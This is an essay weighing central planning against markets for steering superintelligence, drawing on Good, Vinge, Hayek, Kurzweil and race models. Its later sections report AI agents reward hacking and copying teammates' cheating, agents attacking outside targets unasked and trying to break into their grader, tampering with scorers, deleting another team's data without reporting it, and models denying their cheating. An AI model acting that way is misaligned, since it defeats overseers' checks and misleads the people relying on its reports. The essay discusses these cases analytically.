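# Planning a technological singularity or leaving it to the market

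## What it would mean to plan a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which superhuman machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to predict or control. Most accounts centre on a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Several companies are competing to build one, and people disagree about whether anyone should direct the effort. Some would leave it to the market. Others would correct the market, slow the work by law, or hand it to a single public body. Comparing these positions requires knowing what there is to plan and whether a plan could make a difference.

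### Two claims in one word

The term goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam (1958) paraphrased it in his memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, writing that this progress seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life as people know it could not go on. The passage does not mention thinking machines.

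The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

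Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted Good's proviso. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, whether through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology, and he described the result as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, fast progress would only produce more technology than people would ever properly absorb.

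Vinge's account combines the claim that change speeds up with the claim that people lose control of it, but either could be true without the other. Good's docile machine would give very fast change under human direction. People could also lose control without an explosion, by handing one decision after another to machines over several decades and finding at the end that they could not take the decisions back.

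In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a related distinction between three schools of thought about the singularity: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The discussion site LessWrong associates them with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can forecast it, while Vinge's holds that forecasting fails. The difference matters a good deal for planning, because planners can work from forecasts if Kurzweil's school is right, but can at best choose the starting point if Vinge's is.

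### Whether it will happen at all

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Defenders of the hypothesis tend to imagine a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and ordinary exponential growth gets there slowly. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which is faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. In one model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

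Curves like that have misled people before. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of machine intelligence:

- **Good ideas get harder to find.** Drug companies won more than forty US approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept up their famous pace of improvement from 1971 to 2014 only by pouring in money and people while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.
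- **One bottleneck is enough.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot touch the remaining tenth, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Factories, mines and power supplies are plausible candidates for the stubborn tenth.
- **Physics and money set limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new plants cost billions of dollars.
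- **More computing buys less than it seems to.** Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

Thorstad argues that machine researchers would also face the first problem, because easy discoveries are scarce no matter who does the research.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* partly answers the bottleneck argument. It separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, chip design, and chip production. Software alone might drive an explosion. If it didn't, software and chip design together might, and if those weren't enough, all three loops might. But chip production has the longest delays because it needs new factories. This supports part of Thorstad's point, and an explosion that depended on new factories would leave people more time to react.

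As of December 2026, the most capable models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July that the world was already in the singularity, but he described it as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity.

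Altman's version includes the claim about speed but not the claim about control. Thorstad's argument is compatible with much of it, including the speed-up that evaluators have since measured in AI research, because he allows for rapid early growth and denies only that it lasts through many orders of magnitude. His argument is strong against Bostrom's figure of eighteen months. It does much less to show that people will stay in control, since a machine could outpace a legislature or run a company without being as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. There is therefore still a case for thinking about how to steer AI, even if Thorstad is right that rapid growth won't last.

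### Whether choices now make a difference

The AI researcher Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, detached the issue from speed altogether. He used "Transcension" for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind that technology brings about at any pace, even a linear one. A singularity is the fast variety. Goertzel then asked how much the way people reach such a change affects what comes after it, and set out three possibilities:

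1. Many different end states are possible, and choices made now help to determine which one arrives.
2. Whatever people do now, mind and reality settle into the same basic state. Goertzel borrowed the word "attractor" for this from the study of dynamical systems, where it means a pattern that a system tends to reach from many starting points.
3. The change carries humans into a domain that other minds already occupy, and how humans got there has no significant effect on it.

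If every path to a singularity leads to the same outcome, or to a world that others already run, the only ethical question is whether that outcome is better than having no singularity. People should then seek a singularity or avoid it, without worrying about the details of how it happens. Aiming for one kind of singularity over another makes sense only if different paths lead to different outcomes. Goertzel said he had no idea how to assign probabilities to these three possibilities.

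Planning a singularity can do harm even if our choices have no effect on the end state, because a government with enough power to direct the world's most advanced research can do a lot of damage with that power. Not knowing whether our choices matter is therefore not enough reason to plan. What happens before the end state also matters to the people who live through it, and Goertzel's scheme leaves them out because it compares only end states.

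Vinge thought that no law could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. But he also wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push can start an avalanche. This places him close to Goertzel's first possibility, though he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

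### The people who decided to act

Some futurists concluded that because people might be able to influence a singularity, they should act. Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian", which first meant only someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky asked Plus for ownership of the word and gave it a stricter meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and works to that end", so believing that it will happen is not enough. Kurzweil later used the word for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which does not require action.

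Yudkowsky's movement grew partly out of the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s that wanted to overcome human biological limits through technology. The Observer (1995) identified the economics of Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek as among their sources. Their leading writer, More (1998), argued in *The Extropian Principles* that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy. He preferred many simultaneous experiments to one central scheme, but he also rejected passive waiting. The Extropians trusted that many people, each pursuing their own projects, would bring about progress.

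The early Singularitarians kept much of this. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, partly because he feared that a war fought with molecular machines would come first, and he opposed bans and regulation. He wrote that suppressing technologies to navigate the future was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states or terrorists, and that a law against one technology would make it easier to pass laws against the rest. Within months of helping to found the Singularity Institute in 2000, he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from hastening its arrival to making it friendly.

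### Four decisions and a scale

In 2000, Yudkowsky thus favoured planning in one sense and opposed it in another, which suggests that the word is too broad. Planning a singularity can be split into four decisions: whether to build superintelligence, when to build it, who should build it, and what aims to give it. The last includes alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. From here on, "steering" means any deliberate collective effort to influence one or more of these decisions.

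The decisions can be separated in theory, but in practice they depend on one another. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. If he was right, nobody can settle the aims without also doing something about who builds and when. If every path led to the same end state, as in Goertzel's second possibility, only the decision whether to build would have a lasting effect.

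The table ranks the main options by how much control over these decisions each shifts from firms to governments.

| Degree of steering | What public authorities do | Which decisions they take over |
|---|---|---|
| General law | Enforce property, contract and liability for all businesses alike | None directly |
| Rules for AI | Require tests, disclosure or licences from frontier developers | Part of who builds, and with what aims |
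| Pacing | Limit how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work and politics can keep up | When |
| Central project | Give one state-run or international body exclusive authority to build the most advanced AI | Who builds, and through that body when and with what aims |

A ban is hard to place in the ranking because it demands more of a state than pacing does, since it has to stop everyone, but unlike a central project it gives nobody control of the machine. None of these options requires a blueprint. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann expected any search for automatically safe channels for progress to fail, and thought the only safety available lay in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment". The post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces the essay's best-known lines.

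Even the top row of the table involves a good deal of government. A company that trains a model needs legal title to its chips and software, contracts that a court will enforce against suppliers and staff, and some rule about who pays when the product injures a stranger. The choice of liability rule changes what companies build. A developer that must pay for all the harm its model causes will test more than one that pays only when a victim can prove carelessness. Two countries could therefore both claim to leave AI to the market and end up with quite different AI. More was hostile to central control, but he favoured the rule of law over the arbitrary rule of authorities.

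The defenders of the market reject a designer. They expect a spontaneous order, Hayek's term for an order that arises from many people's separate choices, which the economics site Econlib calls "an unintended order of intentional action". Hayek preferred such an order because, he argued, no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among all those people. In July 1996, Goertzel asked on the Extropians' mailing list why, if an economy is a complex system with many possible solutions, anyone should assume that it converges on the best one. More (1996) quoted his message in a reply, *Re: The Extropian Principles (Spontaneous Order)*.

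### Rights and dignity

Each step towards a central project shifts power from private companies to whoever runs the state, so the choice bears directly on human rights, the claims that every person has simply by being human. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, begins from the equal dignity of all human beings, and the two 1966 covenants that turned it into treaty law say that the rights derive from that dignity. Dignity here means the equal worth of every person, regardless of talent or usefulness, which matters if machines come to outdo people at most kinds of work. Some rights protect people from the state, which may not torture them, censor them or lock them up without cause. Others require the state to stop employers, companies and neighbours from doing comparable harm, and to secure basic goods such as schooling. Human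 rights treaties bind states and, as a rule, not companies, so someone harmed by a frontier developer has to turn to the state for a remedy. If a state-run central project harms someone, they have to seek a remedy from the same state that runs it.

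## The case for leaving it to the market

People who would leave superintelligence to the market usually agree that someone should plan it, but disagree with their opponents about who. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) described the dispute over economic planning the same way, and its reasoning is still the best place to start.

### Who does the planning

Hayek used "planning" for any connected set of decisions about how to use available resources, so shopkeepers plan as well as ministries. Under central planning, one authority draws up a single plan for the whole economy, while under competition many people make separate plans and adjust them to one another. Between the two he placed monopoly, in which organised industries do the planning, and he remarked that many people talk about this option but few like it when they see it.

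Hayek thought that whether planning or the market works better depends on which makes fuller use of what people know. Economists could already work out the best use of resources if one person knew everybody's wants and every available means of meeting them. Hayek called that a problem of pure logic and said that no society ever faces it, because no one person has all the facts. Different people hold different pieces of them, which are incomplete and often contradict each other.

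Some of this knowledge is scientific knowledge of general rules. Hayek granted that a well-chosen body of experts might command it best, though someone would still have to choose the experts. But people also have knowledge of what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and someone else notices a machine that stands idle half the week. A planner can't get such facts from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

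Change makes the planner's job harder. If everything went as expected, one long-term plan might be enough. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that the people closest to a change should decide how to respond to it.

Those people still need to know how their decisions fit with everyone else's, and they learn this from prices. In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. Tin becomes more expensive, so its users use less of it, without needing to know which of these happened. Some switch to substitutes, which become scarcer, so the people who already used those cut back too. The effect spreads to the substitutes for the substitutes and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although nobody gave an order and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

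Hayek's claims for this system were fairly modest. He conceded that the adjustments are never perfect and that people stumbled on prices without understanding them. But nobody, he said, had yet designed an alternative that preserved certain things even the system's critics value, such as the freedom to choose one's own pursuits. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* explains where he went beyond his mentor, Ludwig von Mises, who had also complained that socialism gives people too little incentive to work well. Hayek's argument holds even if incentives are not a problem. It is therefore relevant to AI, because a tireless and perfectly obedient machine would solve the incentive problem but could still lack the necessary knowledge.

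### The same argument about AI

Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody knows in advance which designs will work, what people will want to do with them, or which safeguards they will accept. Companies find out by trying things. For example, a model that refuses every question about poisons is useless to a toxicologist, but one that answers every question will sooner or later help a murderer. The right setting differs between a hospital and a school, and the people who work there will notice a bad one long before a ministry does. Prices also help coordinate the use of computer chips, as they do with tin. If AI developers buy up one kind of memory chip, a phone maker sees the price rise and changes its design, without needing to know who is training what.

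Hayek's argument applies much better to millions of people finding uses for an AI model than to training one. Training a frontier model depends heavily on scientific and engineering knowledge, which Hayek was willing to leave to experts. A government could probably acquire most of this knowledge by hiring enough of the right people. The 1945 essay therefore doesn't show that a state would fail if it built the most advanced AI centrally and left its uses to the market. The case for competition between developers also depends on the claim that research is uncertain, and that several companies with different hunches will find good designs and safeguards that a single project would miss.

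Hayek's remark about the halfway house is awkward for supporters of both planning and the market. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If they agreed, with a government's approval, on how fast to advance, they would come close to the monopoly Hayek described. But an industry with so few firms is already some way from the competition he defended.

### Whether AI could replace prices

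Hayek assumed that no single mind could hold all the relevant knowledge. A superintelligence might be able to, and this possibility has revived a century-old argument among economists.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recounts earlier attempts to plan economies with computers. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a Soviet computer network that would allocate resources without private property or market prices, which worried the CIA enough that it set up a task force. The Soviet authorities eventually balked at the cost, equivalent to more than a trillion dollars today. The Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and expected a computer to solve the same equations in under half a second. Chile's socialist government tried a version with telex machines in 1971, but the 1973 coup ended it.

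Several people have since taken up the idea. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that access to all kinds of data would make the planned economy bigger. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that an AI could embody the knowledge and preferences of many or even all humans. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig address Hayek most directly, arguing that cameras, sensors and language models can capture know-how that people have never managed to write down, and that decentralised decision-making could therefore lose its traditional advantage.

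Cosmos Institute replies that some knowledge is hard to capture. In its example, a bank manager meets a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong. She has picked up on his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record, and that decision already takes the kind of judgement the model is supposed to learn.

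This reply is not very secure, because it depends on what AI can't yet do and gets weaker with each new model. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of knowledge that people can't put into words, thought that no theoretical schooling could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute concedes this, and answers that driving is mostly seeing and moving, while the bank manager has to interpret another person.

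A better reply applies however capable the machine is. Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke, in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order*, argue that prices come from real bidding for scarce goods, rather than existing as facts for a computer to collect. They add that entrepreneurs keep changing prices by testing guesses about what people will want. Mises had argued in 1920 that without a market for capital goods, a planner can't work out whether sending steel to the railways instead of the hospitals adds value or destroys it.

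Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and customers discovered that they wanted it. As Cosmos Institute points out, no amount of data on what people said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because the product partly created the preference.

This shows that a planner would have to experiment, but not that only private firms can. A planning machine could put an odd product on sale in one city and watch what happened, as Sony in effect did. Cosmos Institute answers that nobody has built such a machine, and that anyone who wants to abolish the price system in favor of one has to prove that it would work. That seems fair, but a reader of the essay made a good point in reply. Even if perfect planning may be impossible, a state with much better sensors and models could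 still plan far more than states do now, and could do significant damage in the process.

Marginal Revolution adds that millions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, will buy and sell within the economy, rather than one AI observing it from outside. The post argues that this will make the economy harder to predict as computers become more powerful. It assumes that no AI will get far ahead of the others. That may be right, but people have most reason to doubt it in a singularity.

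Other proposals would keep prices but change what people pay for. Under today's contracts, people mostly pay for hours, subscriptions or attention. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute suggest AI intermediaries that would pool consumers, judge whether a product had benefited them, and pay the supplier accordingly. Cosmos Institute objects that the intermediary would have to turn each person's idea of a good life into criteria a machine can assess, and that most people would never inspect the result.

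Even if the market side were entirely right in the calculation debate, that would settle less than it seems to, because the debate is about replacing the whole price system, and most proposals for steering AI would leave nearly all of it in place. A government can license a frontier developer or run a laboratory without setting the price of bread.

### Human values through market acceptance

While the arguments so far concern efficiency, Kurzweil (2005) defended markets as a way to get human values into machines. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he admitted that there is no absolute protection against strong AI, his term for machines that match and then exceed human intelligence. He recommended an open free-market system of incremental progress "in which each step is subject to market acceptance". He thought this would give technology the best chance of embodying widely held values, though he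 called the argument subtle.

The argument is roughly that strong AI will come from many separate projects, each of which has to offer something people want. Customers will reject the steps they dislike, so developers will drop them. People will also build the technology into their infrastructure and eventually their bodies and brains, and it will share their values "because it will be us". Kurzweil thought secretive government programmes would do worse because they would push other development underground, and dangerous uses would probably come to dominate.

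His main evidence was the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. A largely unregulated industry dealt with them one at a time, without an overall plan, and the damage has been small compared with the benefits of computers. He contrasted this with medicine, where new health technologies took five to ten years to be approved in the United States. He estimated that delaying treatments for heart disease led to a million American deaths a year.

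Kurzweil acknowledged that most computer viruses don't kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more seriously to something lethal. No doubt they would, but the industry learned to stop viruses by being attacked, which is a poor way to learn about anything that might kill millions the first time.

He was also less of a free-marketeer than the famous sentence suggests. He accepted safety regulation and the occasional temporary moratorium, and he asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year for defences against new technologies. His main strategy for strong AI, which he admitted was vague, was to foster tolerance, liberty and respect for knowledge in society and hope that the machines would adopt them.

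Market acceptance tests only what a buyer can see. Customers can reject a rude or useless chatbot, but they can't see what aims a model would pursue if it had much more power, and they can't reject a flaw that hasn't shown up yet. The merger with humanity hasn't happened. The leading models run in data centres under their developers' control, so whatever values they have come mostly from those companies' training.

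The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, took a harder line in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. He invoked Hayek's knowledge problem against central planning and described markets and technology as a machine that drives itself upwards. He argued that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called this a form of murder. He treated existential risk, the danger that a technology will wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it, as one of the bad ideas that hold progress back.

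Andreessen is right that delay has victims, and anyone who wants to slow AI should count them. But he leaves out how much delay might lower the chance of a catastrophe, which determines whether it would save more lives than it loses. Suppose, using Kurzweil's figure, that a year's delay leads to a million deaths, and that researchers use the year to make a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people less likely. On average, the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in eight thousand. Nobody knows whether a year of safety work would achieve that, but the threshold is low, and anyone who dismisses delay has to argue that the true reduction is even smaller.

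### Many machines or one

Another argument for competition holds even if any particular AI might turn out badly. The computer scientist Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, have argued that a world of many AIs that have to respect one another's rights and those of people would be safer than a single supreme machine, even a well-meaning one. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer who founded the institute with Peterson, proposed something similar in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described superhuman abilities spread over many separate services, each built for a limited task, instead of one agent with its own goals.

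The idea resembles the separation of powers in a constitution. A mistake in the aims of a lone superintelligence affects everything, but if there are thousands, one that wants more resources has to buy them or persuade somebody to hand them over, because the rest have an interest in stopping theft. People don't have to get the aims of every machine exactly right, but they do have to get the rules right, and the machines have to be roughly equal in strength so that they can enforce those rules on one another.

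They also have to be willing to, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will be. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped surprisingly little, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

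The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents were teammates, so the experiments don't refute Miller and Peterson, who have in mind machines with different owners and competing interests. Rivals have more reason than teammates to expose cheating. But agents that trade with one another also see one another's work, and many of them will be copies of the same few models. If those copies share a weakness, they will be much less effective at checking one another than independent machines would be.

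Another worry is that the machines might stop respecting the rights of people, who might be much weaker than any of them. Defenders can point out that weak people keep their property today, because a strong man who robbed pensioners, even if he could get away with it, would undermine the law that protects his own savings. This argument works as long as AIs and humans depend on the same legal system. If the machines could enforce agreements among themselves without that system, they would have less reason to respect people's rights.

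### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, has tried to use competition to make AI safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes what he calls the "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces then push its rivals to copy it.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice it is known for, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt any safety technique that Anthropic publishes. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one directs it.

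Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but by staying in the lead it also speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical of the strategy. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and thinks the present contest for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst possible outcomes. He also points out that Anthropic is winning that contest and preparing to sell shares to the public. The theory that it is safest for the responsible company to stay ahead is convenient for the company that is ahead. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond Amodei's stories about recruits.

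Some of the evidence comes from Amodei's own change of mind. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to break into the system that was grading them.

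In November Amodei still called the race to the top a powerful way to counteract the race to the bottom, and he presents pacing as a way of encouraging it. But he no longer relies on it alone. In September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and he called on governments to make the other frontier developers do the same. He probably would not have called for this if he had expected recruits and customers to persuade those developers in time.

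A practice can spread through hiring and sales if a company gains more from it than it loses. Publishing a safety technique may well meet that condition. Slowing down unilaterally usually doesn't, because the company gives up part of its lead to rivals that haven't slowed. Race models describe this problem. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, but other companies don't have to do the same.

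If safe practices do spread, they should show up in how models behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

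Four of the rates below come from Gray Swan's page. The Gemini 3.8 Flash rate comes from Faisal's article, and the rates for the two Claude models and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
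| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Some of the worst models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and came from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so the rest of the industry has not caught up with whatever OpenAI does to prevent cheating.

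One set of results can't show whether the gap is closing, because that would take the same test repeated over several years. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rates don't simply measure how much each company cares about safety. The results also offer the market side some support. The company whose agents caused the Hugging Face incident in July had the lowest rate by December, which is consistent with firms learning from embarrassing mistakes. A private startup published the comparison, so customers who care about cheating can now act on it.

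It isn't yet clear how much buyers care about cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Companies kept buying frontier models anyway. A buyer may reasonably accept some cheating in return for a cheap and capable assistant, but the same behaviour in a much more powerful system could harm many people who had no part in the purchase.

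### Errors that nobody can correct

The most serious objection to the market case is that Hayek's argument depends on people being able to recover from their mistakes. A shipper who misjudges the demand for cargo space loses money on one voyage and does better on the next. Trial and error works if mistakes come to light quickly, stay fairly small and leave people able to try again. Building a superintelligence with the wrong aims may meet none of these conditions. Just before he recommends the market, Kurzweil quotes Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its first design must contain "zero nonrecoverable errors". Trial and error can't meet that standard because it relies on making mistakes and learning from them.

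Hayek was also addressing a different problem, how people put scarce resources to good use. They can learn what they need to know for that from prices, such as the price of tin, but a developer has no price from which to learn how likely its next model is to escape control. An insurer might try to set one, but it couldn't pay out after a catastrophe that had destroyed the insurer and its customers.

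The best reply is that planners would face the same irreversible event and know less about it. A central project would pursue one programme, perhaps in secret, with no rival's work to compare it with. Competing companies regularly have small failures, and outsiders hear about many of them. The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet it helped change the mind of the head of a rival company.

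Amodei's own account gives this reply some support. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers now have a great deal to study because companies kept building. If Thorstad is right that rapid growth won't last, there should be time for many more warnings before any machine becomes impossible to correct.

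This is a good argument against a central project, but a much weaker one against pacing. Pacing leaves many developers in the field and gives each of them more time to find out what went wrong with one model before building the next. Hayek wanted decisions made by people who could adapt quickly to change. If AI designs its successor before anyone has understood the last failure, even the people closest to the work are not adapting.

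Small failures are also useful only if they resemble the large failure. A model might behave well only while people could switch it off. It would pass every step of Kurzweil's test, and each time customers would be right to accept it based on the evidence they had.

In defending prices, Cosmos Institute argues that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its price system makes an irreversible bet on everyone's behalf, so the burden of proof lies with those who want to dismantle it. A company that builds a superintelligence may also be making an irreversible bet on everyone's behalf. If so, the same principle counts against the market here, because the company should have to show that its machine is safe, and finding a willing buyer is not enough to show that.

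## The case for correcting the market

People who want to correct the market start from the fact that catastrophic risk has no price. They accept most of Hayek's argument about how prices coordinate the use of a resource such as tin, and they would let several companies keep competing to build the most advanced AI. But they want governments to change those companies' incentives through safety rules, compulsory tests, taxes, subsidies or controls on the pace of development.

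### Who pays for a disaster

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A factory owner whose smoke drifts over the town may mean no harm, but because the smoke costs him nothing, he produces more of it than he would if he had to pay his neighbours' medical bills.

A frontier developer is in much the same position with catastrophic risk. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could run an extra round of tests for $5 billion, and the tests would lower the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. On average, the tests would save the world $100 billion, twenty times their cost. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so the tests would save them only $1 billion. A board that looked after its shareholders would skip the tests. The directors would presumably also consider the risk to their own lives and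 their families', but that still leaves out nearly everyone else.

AI also has positive externalities. A company that sells a cancer drug designed by AI earns less than the drug is worth to patients, so the market may undersupply good uses of AI as well as safety. This is a fair reason not to tax all AI research. It is a weaker reason to rush, because much of what a company gains by being first comes at its rivals' expense. A company that launches a model three months before a competitor's similar one may win customers worth billions, while the world only gets the same benefits three months sooner.

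### When an error is final

Irreversible errors are as much of a problem for a regulator as for Kurzweil's market. A government can tax smoke, see how much is left and adjust the tax, but it has to correct the market before a catastrophe happens, using estimates of a risk nobody has observed.

Small risks of irreversible error add up. If a developer releases two models a year, and each independently carries a 1% chance of such an error, its chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 82%. If five developers do the same, the chance that all five avoid one is about 37%. Each release looks reasonable on its own, and the safety record remains clean until the first disaster.

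Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. A society that postpones a launch for a year can still go ahead later, when it knows more, but it can't undo a launch. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". A company in a race gets little of it, because a rival may launch while it waits.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between teams to build the first AI. The teams skimp on safety even though a disaster is the worst outcome for every one of them, so the result doesn't depend on companies escaping the harm a disaster causes.

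Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety is the chance that the team's AI, if it comes first, works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster if *e* is 1.

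Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader's choice follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the gap in capability by dropping precautions. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − *D* to the follower.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader succeeds and nothing when the leader causes a disaster. On average that is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
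3. The follower gains by overtaking if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.
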